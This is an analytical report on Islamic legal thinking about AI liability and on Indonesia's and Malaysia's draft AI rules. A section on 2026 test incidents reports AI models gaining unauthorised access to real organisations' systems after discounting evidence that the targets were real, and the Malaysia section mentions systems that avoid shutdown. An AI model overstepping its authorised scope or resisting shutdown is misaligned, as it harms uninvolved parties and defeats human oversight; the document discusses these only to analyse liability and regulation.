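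In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), Ezieddin Elmahjub distinguishes two readings of *maslaha* (benefit) that can support different conclusions about AI. In the first, benefit means welfare, and Muslims may argue for building whatever AI infrastructure does the most good overall. In the second, it means fulfilling duties to God and to other people, and a good result cannot excuse breaking them. For example, a jurist who takes the first view might approve facial recognition if it reduces crime enough, while one who takes the second might still reject it because the Quran (49:12) forbids spying.

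Elmahjub finds support for both readings in Islamic jurisprudence. He also thinks that Western ideas have dominated debates on AI ethics and that international standards should draw on several traditions. His proposal acknowledges disagreement more openly than a charter that refers to "Islamic values" without defining them. It is less helpful to an official who has to approve or reject the cameras quickly, because pluralism widens the range of arguments she should hear without settling which one should prevail.

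Defenders of the purposes reply that jurists never meant them to be used alone. Al-Ghazali, who gave the five purposes their classic form in the early twelfth century, discussed an enemy army that advances behind Muslim captives. He allowed Muslims to attack the army, though captives would die, only if the interest was necessary, certain and universal, meaning that the whole community would otherwise be destroyed. He did not allow passengers in a sinking boat to throw one person overboard to save the rest, because their interest was not universal. A government that wants to watch everyone because an attack is possible would fail the test of certainty.

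Critics object that the purposes can justify anything. Al-Ghazali's conditions would prevent this, but they are too strict for most AI policy, since hardly any rule on credit scoring or hiring software concerns the survival of a whole community. For ordinary decisions jurists use looser tests, such as the Academy's 2004 requirement that a benefit be real and general, and much of the critics' objection still holds under those tests. It is strongest on questions such as how much testing a new model needs, where no text closely applies and the jurist has little to rely on besides the purposes and the experts' advice, and weakest where a specific text already protects the interest, as with sexual deepfakes.

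## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

The Academy did not say in Resolution 258 who must compensate the victim when an AI system causes harm. Seven of the 33 papers written for the Doha session dealt mainly with compensation (*daman*). Ashaari and colleagues found that the scholars in all seven held human beings liable according to how much they controlled the system, and used existing rules instead of a new theory. But those rules came from cases about tools, animals, slaves and walls, and who pays for an AI system's mistake depends partly on which of these the system resembles.

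### A tool in someone's hand

The simplest analogy treats the system as a tool. A man who breaks a window with a hammer has broken it himself, so under the rule on direct damage he pays even if he meant no harm. *The Legal Nature of Artificial Intelligence and Related Sharia Rulings* (Almazrouei, Samudin and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI as a tool because it has no will and no *dhimma*, the legal capacity to which jurists attach a person's debts. The paper assigns responsibility to whoever operates the system, supervises it or fails to control it. In Doha, Sa'd al-Khathlan of Saudi Arabia said the manufacturer should also be responsible, paying for technical defects, while the owner or operator should pay for careless use.

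Comparing an AI system to a tool works as long as the user decides what happens. Farhan (2025), in *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, cites an Egyptian scholar, Najla Barakat, who would in some cases allow retaliation against a person who controls a robot that kills, as if the robot were a knife in his hand. But an AI agent, unlike a knife, can select the steps it takes to carry out a task. A clerk who asks an agent to tidy a customer database cannot foresee every command it will run, so it is harder to call him the direct doer if the agent deletes the wrong records.

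Scholars also disagree about whether the machine or the human directly causes the harm. In his Doha paper, Muhammad Nuh al-Qudah of Jordan calls AI a technical cause and the human the direct doer, so the strict rule would apply. Farhan, a Jordanian mufti, calls a self-driving car that kills someone the direct doer. Since a machine cannot be held to account, he compares it to a whale in an old Hanbali text. In that text, a man who throws another into deep water is liable if a whale swallows the victim. But if he throws the victim from a height and a swordsman cuts the falling man in two, the swordsman is liable, because he can be held to account for what he did.

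The whale case is a good reason not to let a company blame its software, but the person who threw the victim into the sea had already done wrong before the whale arrived. A carmaker that tested its car properly and sold it lawfully has done no comparable wrong, so the case does not explain why the carmaker should pay.

Farhan also asks who owes the expiation for such a death. The Quran (4:92) requires the killer to free a slave or, failing that, to fast for two months, which a company cannot do. Shafi'is require expiation from a man whose unlawfully dug well kills a passer-by, so they might also require it from a careless engineer, but someone would have to identify which of the hundreds of engineers who worked on the car was responsible.

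### An animal and its keeper

In their Doha papers, Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates and al-Hasan Jara of Benin compared AI to a riding animal, whose rider pays for damage it does under his control. This comparison suits a system that reacts on its own while a person supervises it, such as a car with a driver ready to take over. Where nobody is in control, jurists start from a hadith that harm done by an animal goes uncompensated. *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-‘Ajma’ Jubar)* applies this hadith to contemporary cases. The keeper then pays only if he was at fault, for instance by ignoring a warning.

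That rule made sense in villages where most households kept animals and everyone ran some risk from the neighbours' livestock. A hospital patient imposes no such risk on a software company, so there is less reason to leave the loss with her.

The classical cases about animals involve a keeper, a rider or a person who provokes the animal, but no manufacturer, because no one designs how an animal behaves. An AI developer shapes how its system behaves and can change that behaviour overnight. A farmer who has kept a bull for years knows whether it gores, but a hospital may get a new version of its software every month and have little time to learn how each one behaves.

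In *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, Sitiris and Busari (2024) draw a more flexible lesson from the ruling on the camel that damaged an orchard. Because that ruling followed local custom, they expect liability for AI to change as customs do. But customs in this field are new, and the companies that write the contracts have the most influence over them.

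### A slave or a child

Some Iranian writers on Islamic law think the tool analogy is too simple for systems that learn. They prefer to compare these systems to a slave with permission to trade, who could buy, sell and take on debts without asking his master about each deal. Under Hanafi law, creditors could have the slave sold if his trading assets did not cover his debts. Under the main Shafi'i rule, they could claim only the trading capital and his earnings, and had to wait until he was freed to collect the rest. In both schools, creditors normally could not claim the master's other wealth.

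Suppose a shop gives a software agent 50,000 ringgit to spend, and it orders perishable goods worth 80,000. If the agent is a tool, the shop has placed the order itself and owes 80,000. If the Shafi'i rule on slaves applies, the supplier can collect 50,000 but will probably never recover the other 30,000, because a slave owes that part only after being freed and earning money, which does not happen to software.

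*The Legal Problem of the Term Intelligent Agent* argues against treating software as an agent, because an agent in law needs personality and capacity, which things lack. A slave could also refuse an order and answered to God for what he did. Comparing software to a slave keeps the limit on the owner's debts but leaves out the person who was accountable. The comparison works even worse for injuries, because a master could hand over the slave instead of paying, while a company that handed over a copy of its software would lose almost nothing.

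A child seems closer to an AI system in one respect, because he is not accountable but still owes compensation. *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a study from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, considers legally dependent persons alongside animals. But if a child has no money, payment is deferred until he can pay, whereas an AI system owns nothing and will not grow up to acquire property. Sitiris and Busari write that a guardian might be responsible for damage a child causes, though the Majalla rules that out.

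*Hajr* is the power to restrict someone's legal dealings. Hanafi jurists allowed the authorities to use it against a reckless mufti, an ignorant physician and a bankrupt who hires out transport he cannot provide. All three may be sane adults, and the purpose is to protect the public. This is a useful precedent for taking an unsafe AI system off the market, but it does not compensate anyone the system has already hurt.

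### A dangerous thing in someone's keeping

In classical Islamic law, the standard example of a dangerous thing is a leaning wall, whose owner pays for the harm it causes only if he ignored a warning. Several modern Arab civil codes, influenced by French law, are stricter about machines and other things that need special care. Whoever has custody of such a thing pays for the harm it causes unless he shows that he could not have prevented it. Almazrouei and colleagues think this rule and the general law of compensation are in principle enough to deal with AI, though they want clearer standards for high-risk uses.

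The modern rule moves the burden of proof from the victim to the guardian. A legislature could defend it on Islamic grounds by citing *Strict Liability in the Islamic Law of Tort* (2021), which argues that classical law already contains liability without fault.

The guardian of a piece of software is harder to identify. The hospital decides when to use it, but often only the supplier can see inside it or change it. French courts had a similar problem with exploding gas cylinders, and sometimes separated control over a thing's use from control over its internal structure. AI would often need the same division, and a victim would then have to work out which guardian to sue.

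### Whether an AI system could be a legal person

A state could instead make the AI system itself liable for compensation by giving it legal personality. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has left the question of legal personality for further study. *Towards Granting of Legal Personality to Autonomous Robots in the UAE* (2023) asks whether Dubai had already begun to grant it through guidelines that call for legal accountability for AI systems. The guidelines don't necessarily do this, because a government can demand accountability for a system and expect a company to provide it.

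Most jurists reject legal personhood for AI because an AI system has no mind, no duties before God and no property. They distinguish the capacity to hold rights and owe debts from the capacity to act with legal effect. All eight Doha papers that focused on capacity concluded that AI is not an accountable person because it lacks reason, free will and moral awareness.

The lack of a mind is a strong argument against an AI system's capacity to act but a weaker one against its capacity to owe, because a newborn baby understands nothing and can still inherit property and owe compensation. Jurists can reply that the baby is a human being who will normally grow into the duties of an adult, and an AI system will not. Ashaari and colleagues criticize many of the papers for treating all AI alike, whether it filters spam or might one day match human thinking. They add that even AI that matched human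 thinking would not be an accountable person.

Supporters of legal personality for AI point to institutions that, like AI systems, have no mind. The founder of an endowment (*waqf*) might give a shop so that its rent supports a school. An administrator rents out the shop, repairs it, and may borrow for it and repay the lender from the rent. In some Shafi'i texts, a mosque can own property. The public treasury inherits from people who leave no heirs, and it can owe blood money when a killer has no group to pay for him. Abideen and Ghani argue in *The Concept of Legal Personality* that endowments, agency and trusteeship served many of the purposes of legal personality before jurists had a term for it.

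The precedent is weaker than it looks, because Hanafis commonly denied that an endowment had a *dhimma* of its own. They held the administrator liable for its debts and let him recover the money from its income. Endowments and treasuries also have assets and human managers. Almazrouei and colleagues point out that Emirati law likewise gives a company its own finances and requires a representative to express its will. An AI system with a fund and a human representative would be much like a small company that runs on software. The old institutions therefore support setting aside money for victims more clearly than treating software as a legal person.

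It matters to a victim whether the system's debt would add to the company's or replace it. Suppose the law requires a fund of 500,000 riyals for each system, and one of them causes a loss of 900,000. If the victim can also sue the company, she may recover everything. If the system is the only debtor, she loses 400,000, and the company keeps the money it earned from the system. That would be hard to reconcile with the maxim that burden follows benefit.

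Farhan describes an airline whose chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the court made the airline pay.

The few scholars who are open to legal personality for AI systems do not want it to free companies from liability. In a Doha paper, Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia set out three possibilities: no capacity, a limited capacity to hold rights and debts, or a capacity to act in certain settings. He combined these with layered responsibility for the people who create, own and use the system. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India cautiously raised the idea of legal personality but would still hold the manufacturer, owner or user liable.

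Sitiris and Busari accept an artificial legal personality for AI, partly on the presumption that whatever isn't prohibited is permitted. But they would hold the owner or operator liable for harm, much as an employer is liable for an employee, so the victim gains little from the AI's legal personality. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims without it. Almazrouei and colleagues recommend extending insurance to new technical risks, and a Muslim state could use *takaful*, the mutual form that many jurists prefer to commercial insurance.

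### A missed tumour

Suppose one firm builds a system that reads medical scans, and another tunes it for a hospital to raise fewer false alarms. Under the hospital's procedure, no radiologist looks at scans the system has cleared. The system clears a scan showing a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. Doctors find the tumour months later, and a court accepts that the delay added 900,000 riyals to the cost of treatment. The hospital's copy of the system is worth 300,000 riyals.

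The tumour did the physical damage, and the missed diagnosis only allowed it to continue. The hospital is therefore at most an indirect cause, and the patient has to prove fault, even if the system is just the hospital's tool. If the same system had steered a surgical robot's blade into an artery, the analysis would naturally start from the strict rule on direct damage. Even then, jurists generally excuse a competent doctor who treats a patient with consent and follows accepted practice. Fayid Sa'id, a British scholar, kept to this approach in his Doha paper and found no liability for medical AI without negligence.

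The table shows the result if the patient cannot prove that any person or company was careless. The results for the slave, the child and the legal person assume that the court treats missing an obvious tumour as the system's own fault.

| Analogy | Who pays | Patient receives (riyals) | Patient bears (riyals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Nobody | 0 | 900,000 |
| Animal | Nobody, because the hospital had no warning | 0 | 900,000 |
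| Slave | The hospital, by giving up the system or its value | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Child | The system, which owns nothing | 0 | 900,000 |
| Leaning wall | Nobody, because the hospital had no warning | 0 | 900,000 |
| Dangerous thing under a modern code | The hospital, unless it shows it could not have prevented the loss | 900,000 | 0 |
| Legal person with a fund of 500,000 | The fund | 500,000 | 400,000 |

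Farhan's description of the duty to compensate for harm from AI as "clear and unproblematic" is fair for a car that hits a pedestrian, but in four of these seven results the patient receives no compensation.

The choice of analogy matters much less if she can prove fault. If the tuning firm reduced the false alarms without testing whether the system still found tumours, its careless work led to the loss and it owes her 900,000. The firm may object that the hospital acted last by sending her home. The hospital can answer that it was like a judge who relied on false witnesses and had good reason to trust them.

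That answer fails if a careful hospital would have had a radiologist check at least some of the cleared scans. The court could then divide the loss by degree of fault, as Almazrouei and colleagues suggest. If the tuning firm was two-thirds to blame, it would pay 600,000 and the hospital 300,000. The firm that built the system would owe nothing unless the flaw predated the tuning. *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) also considers the liability of the licensing institution, which might have approved the system on poor evidence.

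All of this depends on records the patient does not have. She cannot know what the tuning firm tested unless it kept the results and a court orders it to hand them over. Almazrouei and colleagues want the law to make providers document automated decisions and preserve the data, which may help her more than a better analogy would.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models caused harm in tests that were supposed to involve no real victims. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September, it added a fourth incident and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An outside partner had built the test environments. The models were told to break into a fictional target in a simulation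 with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

No human intended to harm the organisations. No Islamic council is known to have ruled on the incidents, so what follows only illustrates how the classical rules might apply.

If the models were tools, the developer is like a hunter who shoots a man he mistook for a deer, because it meant to attack something but was wrong about what the target was. An honest mistake is no defence under Article 914 of the Majalla, so the developer would owe compensation even without proof of carelessness. The mistake would, however, protect it from punishment for a deliberate wrong.

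If the models were animals, the organisations would have to prove fault. A company that tests whether its models can break into computers should check that they are contained, just as anyone who trains a dog to attack should check that the gate is shut. The partner might share the blame, depending on who caused the misconfiguration and who was supposed to check for it.

The developer's knowledge would also count, as it does for the owner of a bull. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier models, but its pre-release tests had given it no warning of behaviour this serious. An owner who has seen his bull charge a fence has some warning, though less than one whose bull has already gored a neighbour. Developers who run such tests have had much clearer notice since the July disclosure.

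Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task, which would be a serious fault in a human. But holding the models accountable would produce a strange result. If the Majalla's rule on orders applied, the developer could blame its own model for following orders, and the organisations would have a claim against a model that has no money.

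The organisations would also have to show a loss that a court can measure. If an intruder deletes records, a judge can treat them as destroyed property and value them. If the intruder only reads the records, nothing is missing, and a classical judge might award little more than the cost of securing the system again, and perhaps not even that.

The tool analogy seems to give the fairest result here, even though the models chose their own steps. The organisations had no part in the tests and no way to guard against them. The developer chose to run a dangerous exercise and stood to learn from it, so the organisations have a stronger case for compensation than the developer has for leaving them with the loss.

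## Indonesia's draft AI regulations

Indonesia has no statute on AI. The government has finished drafting a presidential regulation that would bind companies and ministries, but by early December 2026 there was no report that President Prabowo Subianto had signed it. Until he does, the main national text on AI is a 2023 ethics circular, which companies read alongside general laws on personal data, electronic transactions and copyright.

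### From a circular to a bill

The communications ministry issued Circular Letter No. 9 on 19 December 2023 to guide AI programming businesses and users of public and private electronic systems. Deputy minister Nezar Patria called it "soft regulation" that could form the basis for higher-level rules, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP*. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reports that the minister described it as a bridge to a fuller law.

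In 2025 the ministry set up a national task force with seven working groups, one of them on ethics. EngageMedia (2025) connects the task force's work with UNESCO's 2024 assessment of Indonesia's readiness for AI. VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed* reported that officials held about 21 meetings in six weeks, some with more than 300 people, and hoped to finish by the end of September. They missed that date, and The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025) described continuing debates over which issues to put first and how each institution should turn broad policy into its own rules.

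The ministry had begun with two drafts, a roadmap for developing AI and a set of ethics rules. Setyawati Fitrianggraeni and Tiara Amanda Putri, of a Jakarta law firm, summarised both. According to their summary, the roadmap includes a coordinating task force under the communications minister, a "Sovereign AI Fund", and fast-track projects to predict food prices, screen for tuberculosis and detect hoaxes. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, written for parliament's research service, Budiman (2026) explained that the roadmap would leave existing statutes in place and make officials apply them more consistently.

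The ministry announced on 27 July 2026 that it had finished drafting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*. The next day Nezar said the text had passed review by the other ministries and was waiting for the president, and that a comprehensive AI law would follow (MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026)). By then officials were describing a single regulation on both subjects, so the ministry may have merged the two drafts. On 20 October the government was still preparing the rules, according to Wicaksono's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026).

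On 17 November, Dave Laksono, deputy chair of the parliamentary commission that handles information policy, asked parliament's legislation body to put the promised AI bill on the 2027 legislative programme, and complained that Indonesia had fallen behind Malaysia and Singapore. The legislation body's chair, Bob Hasan, replied that the bill could go on the short-term list if the required academic study was ready, and otherwise on the medium-term list (Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). Listing the bill would not guarantee quick passage, since the personal data bill took more than two years to pass after the government submitted it in 2020.

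### What the ethics draft requires

The most detailed public accounts describe a draft dated 27 January 2026, which may differ from the text now with the president. The drafters kept the principles of the 2023 circular. Makarim & Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026) lists nine: inclusivity; humanity and human rights; security and user protection; accessibility and non-discrimination; transparency; credibility and accountability; personal data protection; sustainable development and the environment; and intellectual property. The circular only recommended these principles, but the regulation would oblige developers, data providers, operators, ministries and users to follow them.

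The duties depend on how much risk a system poses.

| Risk | Test | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Threatens users' safety and human rights | Live facial recognition in public without a legal basis; social scoring | Ban |
| High | Uses specially protected personal data, or may seriously affect rights, safety or essential services | Support for medical diagnosis; credit assessment | Stricter supervision, including a data protection assessment |
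| Low | Little or no threat to rights or safety | Chatbots that give office hours; shopping recommendations | Basic safeguards |

Companies would have to assess their own systems, including how they detect bias and protect privacy, and ministries would report regularly on their sectors. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, these monitoring rules would not apply to sensitive matters of defence and national security, or to non-commercial research. Those covered by the rules would have two years to prepare.

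A religious chatbot is hard to classify under this scheme. If it only repeats published fatwas, it resembles the low-risk information service, but a woman who asks whether her husband's words have divorced her may act on the answer. The high-risk class includes "other sensitive areas", which a ministry could interpret to cover her case.

Human oversight is one of eight subjects that a company's safeguards must cover. In August, Nezar told a conference that AI should support rather than replace human judgment in high-impact decisions, and that people must keep "ultimate accountability". He was thinking mainly of agents that carry out transactions by themselves, where "a mistake is no longer a typo you can edit" (Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*). At a summit in Manila in November, Prabowo also called for human control of AI (Putra (2026),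 in *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*).

Neither man said what the human overseer must be able to do. Suppose an app suspends a motorcycle-taxi driver because its software flagged possible fraud. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on hundreds of these suspensions a day is only nominally in control. The personal data law already lets people object to fully automated decisions, but it does not specify who must hear the objection or how soon.

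Civil-society groups have proposed an answer for the more detailed rules the ministry is drafting under the regulation. In *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA*, a September position paper for the digital rights group SAFEnet and its partners, Ramzy M. (2026) asks that the driver be able to demand review by a person with the competence and authority to reverse the decision. The company would have to send the driver the result and its reasons within fourteen days.

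The same paper calls for companies to keep records for at least five years, showing the time, the input, the output, the model version and the supervisor. Such records would have helped the patient with the missed tumour. The ministry's wording would help her less, because it lets "users" report incidents and defines a user as someone who uses an AI system directly. A patient whose scan goes through hospital software does not use the system directly. Ramzy M. would extend the right to report to anyone an AI system affects.

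The draft has no express penalties. In Makarim & Taira S.'s chart of the complaints process, a company that takes no corrective action faces the "Imposition of Sanctions", but the firm found no article that defines them. The ministry would have to use another law, such as the personal data law, which allows fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue. It could use that law against a company that misused personal data, but there may be no basis for fining a company whose chatbot simply gave dangerous advice.

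This gap seems to be partly a choice. Only statutes and regional regulations may create criminal penalties in Indonesia, but a presidential regulation can include administrative ones, as the 2021 regulation on COVID-19 vaccination did. KORIKA, a body that promotes Indonesian AI research and industry, had asked the government to be careful about sanctions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*. Its request may have influenced the drafters, or they may have wanted to leave penalties to the AI law.

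### Belief in God in the preamble

Pancasila, the state philosophy that Indonesia's founders set out in 1945, has five principles: belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy through deliberation, and social justice. Fitrianggraeni and Putri point out that the drafters referred to Pancasila in the preamble and linked it to human rights, social justice and human dignity. These correspond mainly to Pancasila's second and fifth principles. None of the nine principles that companies must follow mentions God or religion, and neither does the ministry's draft definition of AI ethics, which Ramzy M. quotes.

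The reference to Pancasila therefore has little legal effect. A 2011 law on lawmaking makes Pancasila the source of all state law, and drafters routinely mention Pancasila in texts unrelated to religion. A preamble imposes no duties. A judge could still use the reference to interpret an unclear duty, for example by citing human dignity to decide that the clerk's hundreds of clicks do not count as human control. Pancasila's first principle would not help the judge with that question.

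Some scholars want Pancasila to play a larger role in AI ethics. In 2023 the philosophy faculty of Gadjah Mada University and UNESCO launched recommendations for AI ethics based on Pancasila. The dean, Siti Murtiningsih, acknowledged that its five values were still abstract and needed to be translated into concrete rules (Fakultas Filsafat UGM 2023). *Ethics of Using Artificial Intelligence Reviewed from Pancasila and Bhinneka Tunggal Ika* (Yuwono, Sebastian and colleagues 2026) proposes five principles for AI, the first of which is "Transcendental Responsibility". A state agency that promotes Pancasila published the article, but no ministry has adopted the proposal.

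The first principle would be hard to turn into a duty for software because people can draw opposite conclusions from it. One official might require a chatbot to treat every user's faith with equal respect, while another might require it to refuse any question that casts doubt on religion, which could leave a student of the history of religion without an answer.

Religion already has legal force elsewhere in Indonesian law. The constitution allows statutes to limit rights based on religious values, a 1965 decree criminalizes blasphemy, and the electronic information law covers religious hatred online. Prosecutors could apply these laws to someone who publishes an AI-made video mocking the Prophet, whatever the AI regulation contains.

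The draft's nine principles date from 2023, so they cannot come from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Resolution 258, which the Academy issued in May 2025. The draft's safeguards on benefit and avoiding harm nonetheless resemble the resolution's conditions. UNESCO's involvement is documented, and its 2021 recommendation addresses many of the same issues.

### Who was in the room

Public descriptions of the consultation are too general to show whether MUI, Nahdlatul Ulama, Muhammadiyah or the Ministry of Religious Affairs took part, or what they asked for if they did. Fitrianggraeni and Putri report 443 task force members from government, academia and industry. The communications ministry, Komdigi, also mentions civil society. In such a list, a lecturer at a Muhammadiyah university would come under academia and an official from the religious affairs ministry under government.

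Other groups' contributions are better documented. BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, answered the consultation in writing and offered the ministry its own policy material. Ramzy M. prints each proposed article beside the ministry's draft and names the sources it was modelled on, including the European Union's AI Act and a South Korean law. If officials adopt the five-year rule on records, anyone will be able to identify its probable source. A claim of religious influence would need similar documentation.

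It is also uncertain whether MUI is preparing a general fatwa on AI. Its AI project, MUI GPT, concerns religious questions, as does Nahdlatul Ulama's 2023 ruling. A general fatwa could cover matters such as a Muslim programmer's work on surveillance or a shopkeeper's use of fake product photographs. It would bind them under state law only if a later statute referred to it, as the Islamic Banking Law refers to MUI's fatwas on finance.

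### The case for asking them

Religious organisations can reach people whom a ministry's website does not. Nahdlatul Ulama and Muhammadiyah each have tens of millions of followers and run thousands of schools. Muhammadiyah also runs more than a hundred hospitals, so it would have to comply with the regulation as an operator of AI systems. Officials therefore have the same practical reason for consulting it that they have for consulting any other large hospital group.

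Organisations that have helped to write a rule are more likely to understand its conditions and pass them on. Writing the rules first and asking preachers to explain them afterwards would save time, but the government also went to MUI late over the measles vaccine, and some people repeated only half of the ruling.

A related argument is that many Indonesians would believe a warning about voice-cloning fraud sooner from a local religious teacher than from an official. People trust the teacher because he knows religion and knows them, but this doesn't mean he knows how to test an AI model. The ministry should therefore give more weight to what religious organisations report about scams, or about pupils who confide in chatbots, than to their views on technical standards.

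Supporters also expect religious organisations to defend dignity when officials are thinking about investment. That worry has some basis, since much of the roadmap concerns money and skills. But officials have defended dignity without a fatwa. In January 2026 the communications ministry temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children, and the minister called such images a violation of human rights and dignity. Religious organisations might add more where the harm is less obvious, such as when a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother.

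### A plural state

More than 30 million Indonesians are not Muslim. In 1945, an early draft of the constitution's preamble obliged Muslims to follow sharia. The founders removed this requirement after objections from the largely Christian east, but kept a belief in God that several religions could share. Critics of a religious role in AI policy can argue that a regulation shaped by Muslim scholars would violate that compromise, because non-Muslims, such as Hindu developers in Bali, would also have to obey it.

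Defenders can answer that consulting an organisation does not give it a veto. Industry groups take part without representing the whole nation, and the ministry can also invite the Protestant, Catholic, Hindu, Buddhist and Confucian councils. Under the January draft, a National AI Ethics Forum could bring in civil-society organisations, and it would suit all these religious bodies. This is a good answer if they must give reasons that people of other faiths can assess. It would fail if officials treated the largest group's view as decisive, which is a real risk because politicians want that group's votes.

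Minorities within Islam have more to fear. MUI declared the Ahmadiyya movement deviant in 1980 because its followers believe in a prophet after Muhammad. MUI repeated the declaration in 2005 and asked the government to ban the spread of Ahmadi teachings. In 2008, two ministers and the attorney general ordered Ahmadis to stop spreading their beliefs. In 2011, a mob killed three Ahmadis in the village of Cikeusik, in western Java.

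People disagree about how much the fatwas contributed to such violence. MUI has condemned attacks, and a mob stormed the Ahmadi headquarters near Bogor a few weeks before the 2005 ruling, though 25 years after the first one. The religious organisations also disagree with each other. Abdurrahman Wahid, who led Nahdlatul Ulama before he became president, publicly defended the Ahmadis, so a ministry that excluded every Muslim organisation because of MUI's record would also exclude some of MUI's critics.

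Even if the fatwas caused no violence, officials restricted the Ahmadis as MUI had asked, and technology could make such restrictions easier to apply. In 2018 Jakarta's prosecutors released a phone app that listed religious edicts and banned groups and let users report suspected heresy. An AI system could search millions of posts for Ahmadi teachings without waiting for reports. This history is a strong reason not to let MUI, or any other religious body, decide what AI systems may say about minority beliefs, but a much weaker reason to ignore MUI's views on fraud or deepfakes.

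The January draft protects these minorities less than it seems to. It classifies any system that uses "specific" personal data, as defined in the 2022 personal data law, as high-risk. That category includes health records, fingerprints and bank details, but the law treats religion as general data, like a person's name or nationality. Software that sorts people by faith would therefore be high-risk only if an official judged that it could seriously affect their rights. The ministry could fix this by adding religious belief to the high-risk criteria. Muslim organisations would have good reason to support the change, since their own members are a minority in Bali and Papua.

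## Malaysia's AI Governance Bill

Malaysia plans to pass an AI statute without issuing a regulation first, whereas Indonesia began with a presidential regulation. Malaysia has had voluntary national guidelines on AI ethics since September 2024. On 10 July 2026, the government's National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill that would bind companies, and gave the public three weeks to comment.

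The Bill's timetable has slipped. In November 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to take the framework to Cabinet in June 2026 (Bernama, *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026*, 2025). The consultancy Access Partnership still expected the Bill in parliament by the end of 2026 (*Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill*, 2026). In September 2026 Gobind said the Bill would be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest (The Star, *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027*, 2026), and by 5 October he expected to table it early in the new year (The Star, *Gobind*, 2026). On 24 November he was still telling parliament what the Bill would introduce (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). By early December there was no report that he had tabled it, so the final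 text may differ from the July proposals.

### What the office proposes

The Bill would regulate developers and deployers. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that modifies someone else's model. A deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system. In the missed tumour case, the firm that built the scan reader and the firm that tuned it would both be developers, and the hospital would be the deployer. The Bill would cover a Malaysian hospital even if the software ran on a server abroad. It would exempt personal and household use, and systems used solely for national defence or security.

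Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. Due regard means applying the principles actively, in proportion to what the system could do to people. Under the dignity principle, for example, a company may not put important decisions entirely beyond human review.

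The office defines risk by four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a constitutionally protected liberty, and breach of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describe this list as non-exhaustive. Regulators would weigh how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether it is reversible. They would then place each system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Illustration | Result |
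|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Someone develops or deploys it intending harm | Software built to defraud pensioners | Ban |
| High | Nobody intends harm, but it creates a risk of harm | Software that helps a doctor choose a treatment | Risk assessment, records, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| Low | No foreseeable material harm | A spelling checker | Due regard for the principles, with lighter compliance |

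Companies would have to report incidents, including near misses, to a new central AI authority. Members of the public could also complain to the authority. A patient could do so if hospital software misread her scan, an option she may not have under Indonesia's draft. The authority would investigate, publish findings, run supervised trials and direct companies to reduce risks. It could delegate powers to "sectoral leads", which are existing regulators with expertise in a particular industry.

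In October Gobind told parliament that the Bill would also address systems that act against human instructions or avoid being switched off, citing Anthropic's reports of such behaviour (Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*). His ministry is preparing an AI code of ethics and a safety institute. The institute will sit under AI Malaysia, a state corporation that builds on the National AI Office's work, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*.

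### A ban that depends on intent

The bill's top tier reflects the idea that deliberate harm is the gravest kind, which classical jurists shared. But the doctrine of blocking the means (sadd al-dhara'i) lets a jurist forbid something dangerous without proof of bad intent.

Suppose the developer of an app that undresses women in photographs says he made it for fun. A jurist could still forbid the app, but a Malaysian regulator would have to show that the developer intended harm. Otherwise, the app would fall into the second tier, and he might be able to keep selling it if he assessed the risks and kept records.

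She could try to prove intention as the jurists did, by looking at the weapon. An app that only undresses people is good evidence that its developer expected harm. But expecting harm is not quite the same as intending it, and a court might require proof of intention. Indonesia's January draft partly avoids this problem by banning social scoring regardless of the reason for it.

The top tier also covers more than it appears to. Because breaking any written law counts as harm, the bill, read literally, would classify software designed to help drivers evade parking charges as unacceptable, along with software designed to kill. A swindler who clones voices with a general-purpose model has deployed it with intent to harm, although its developer had no such intent. The ban would presumably stop the swindler and leave the model on the market, but the drafters need to state this in the bill.

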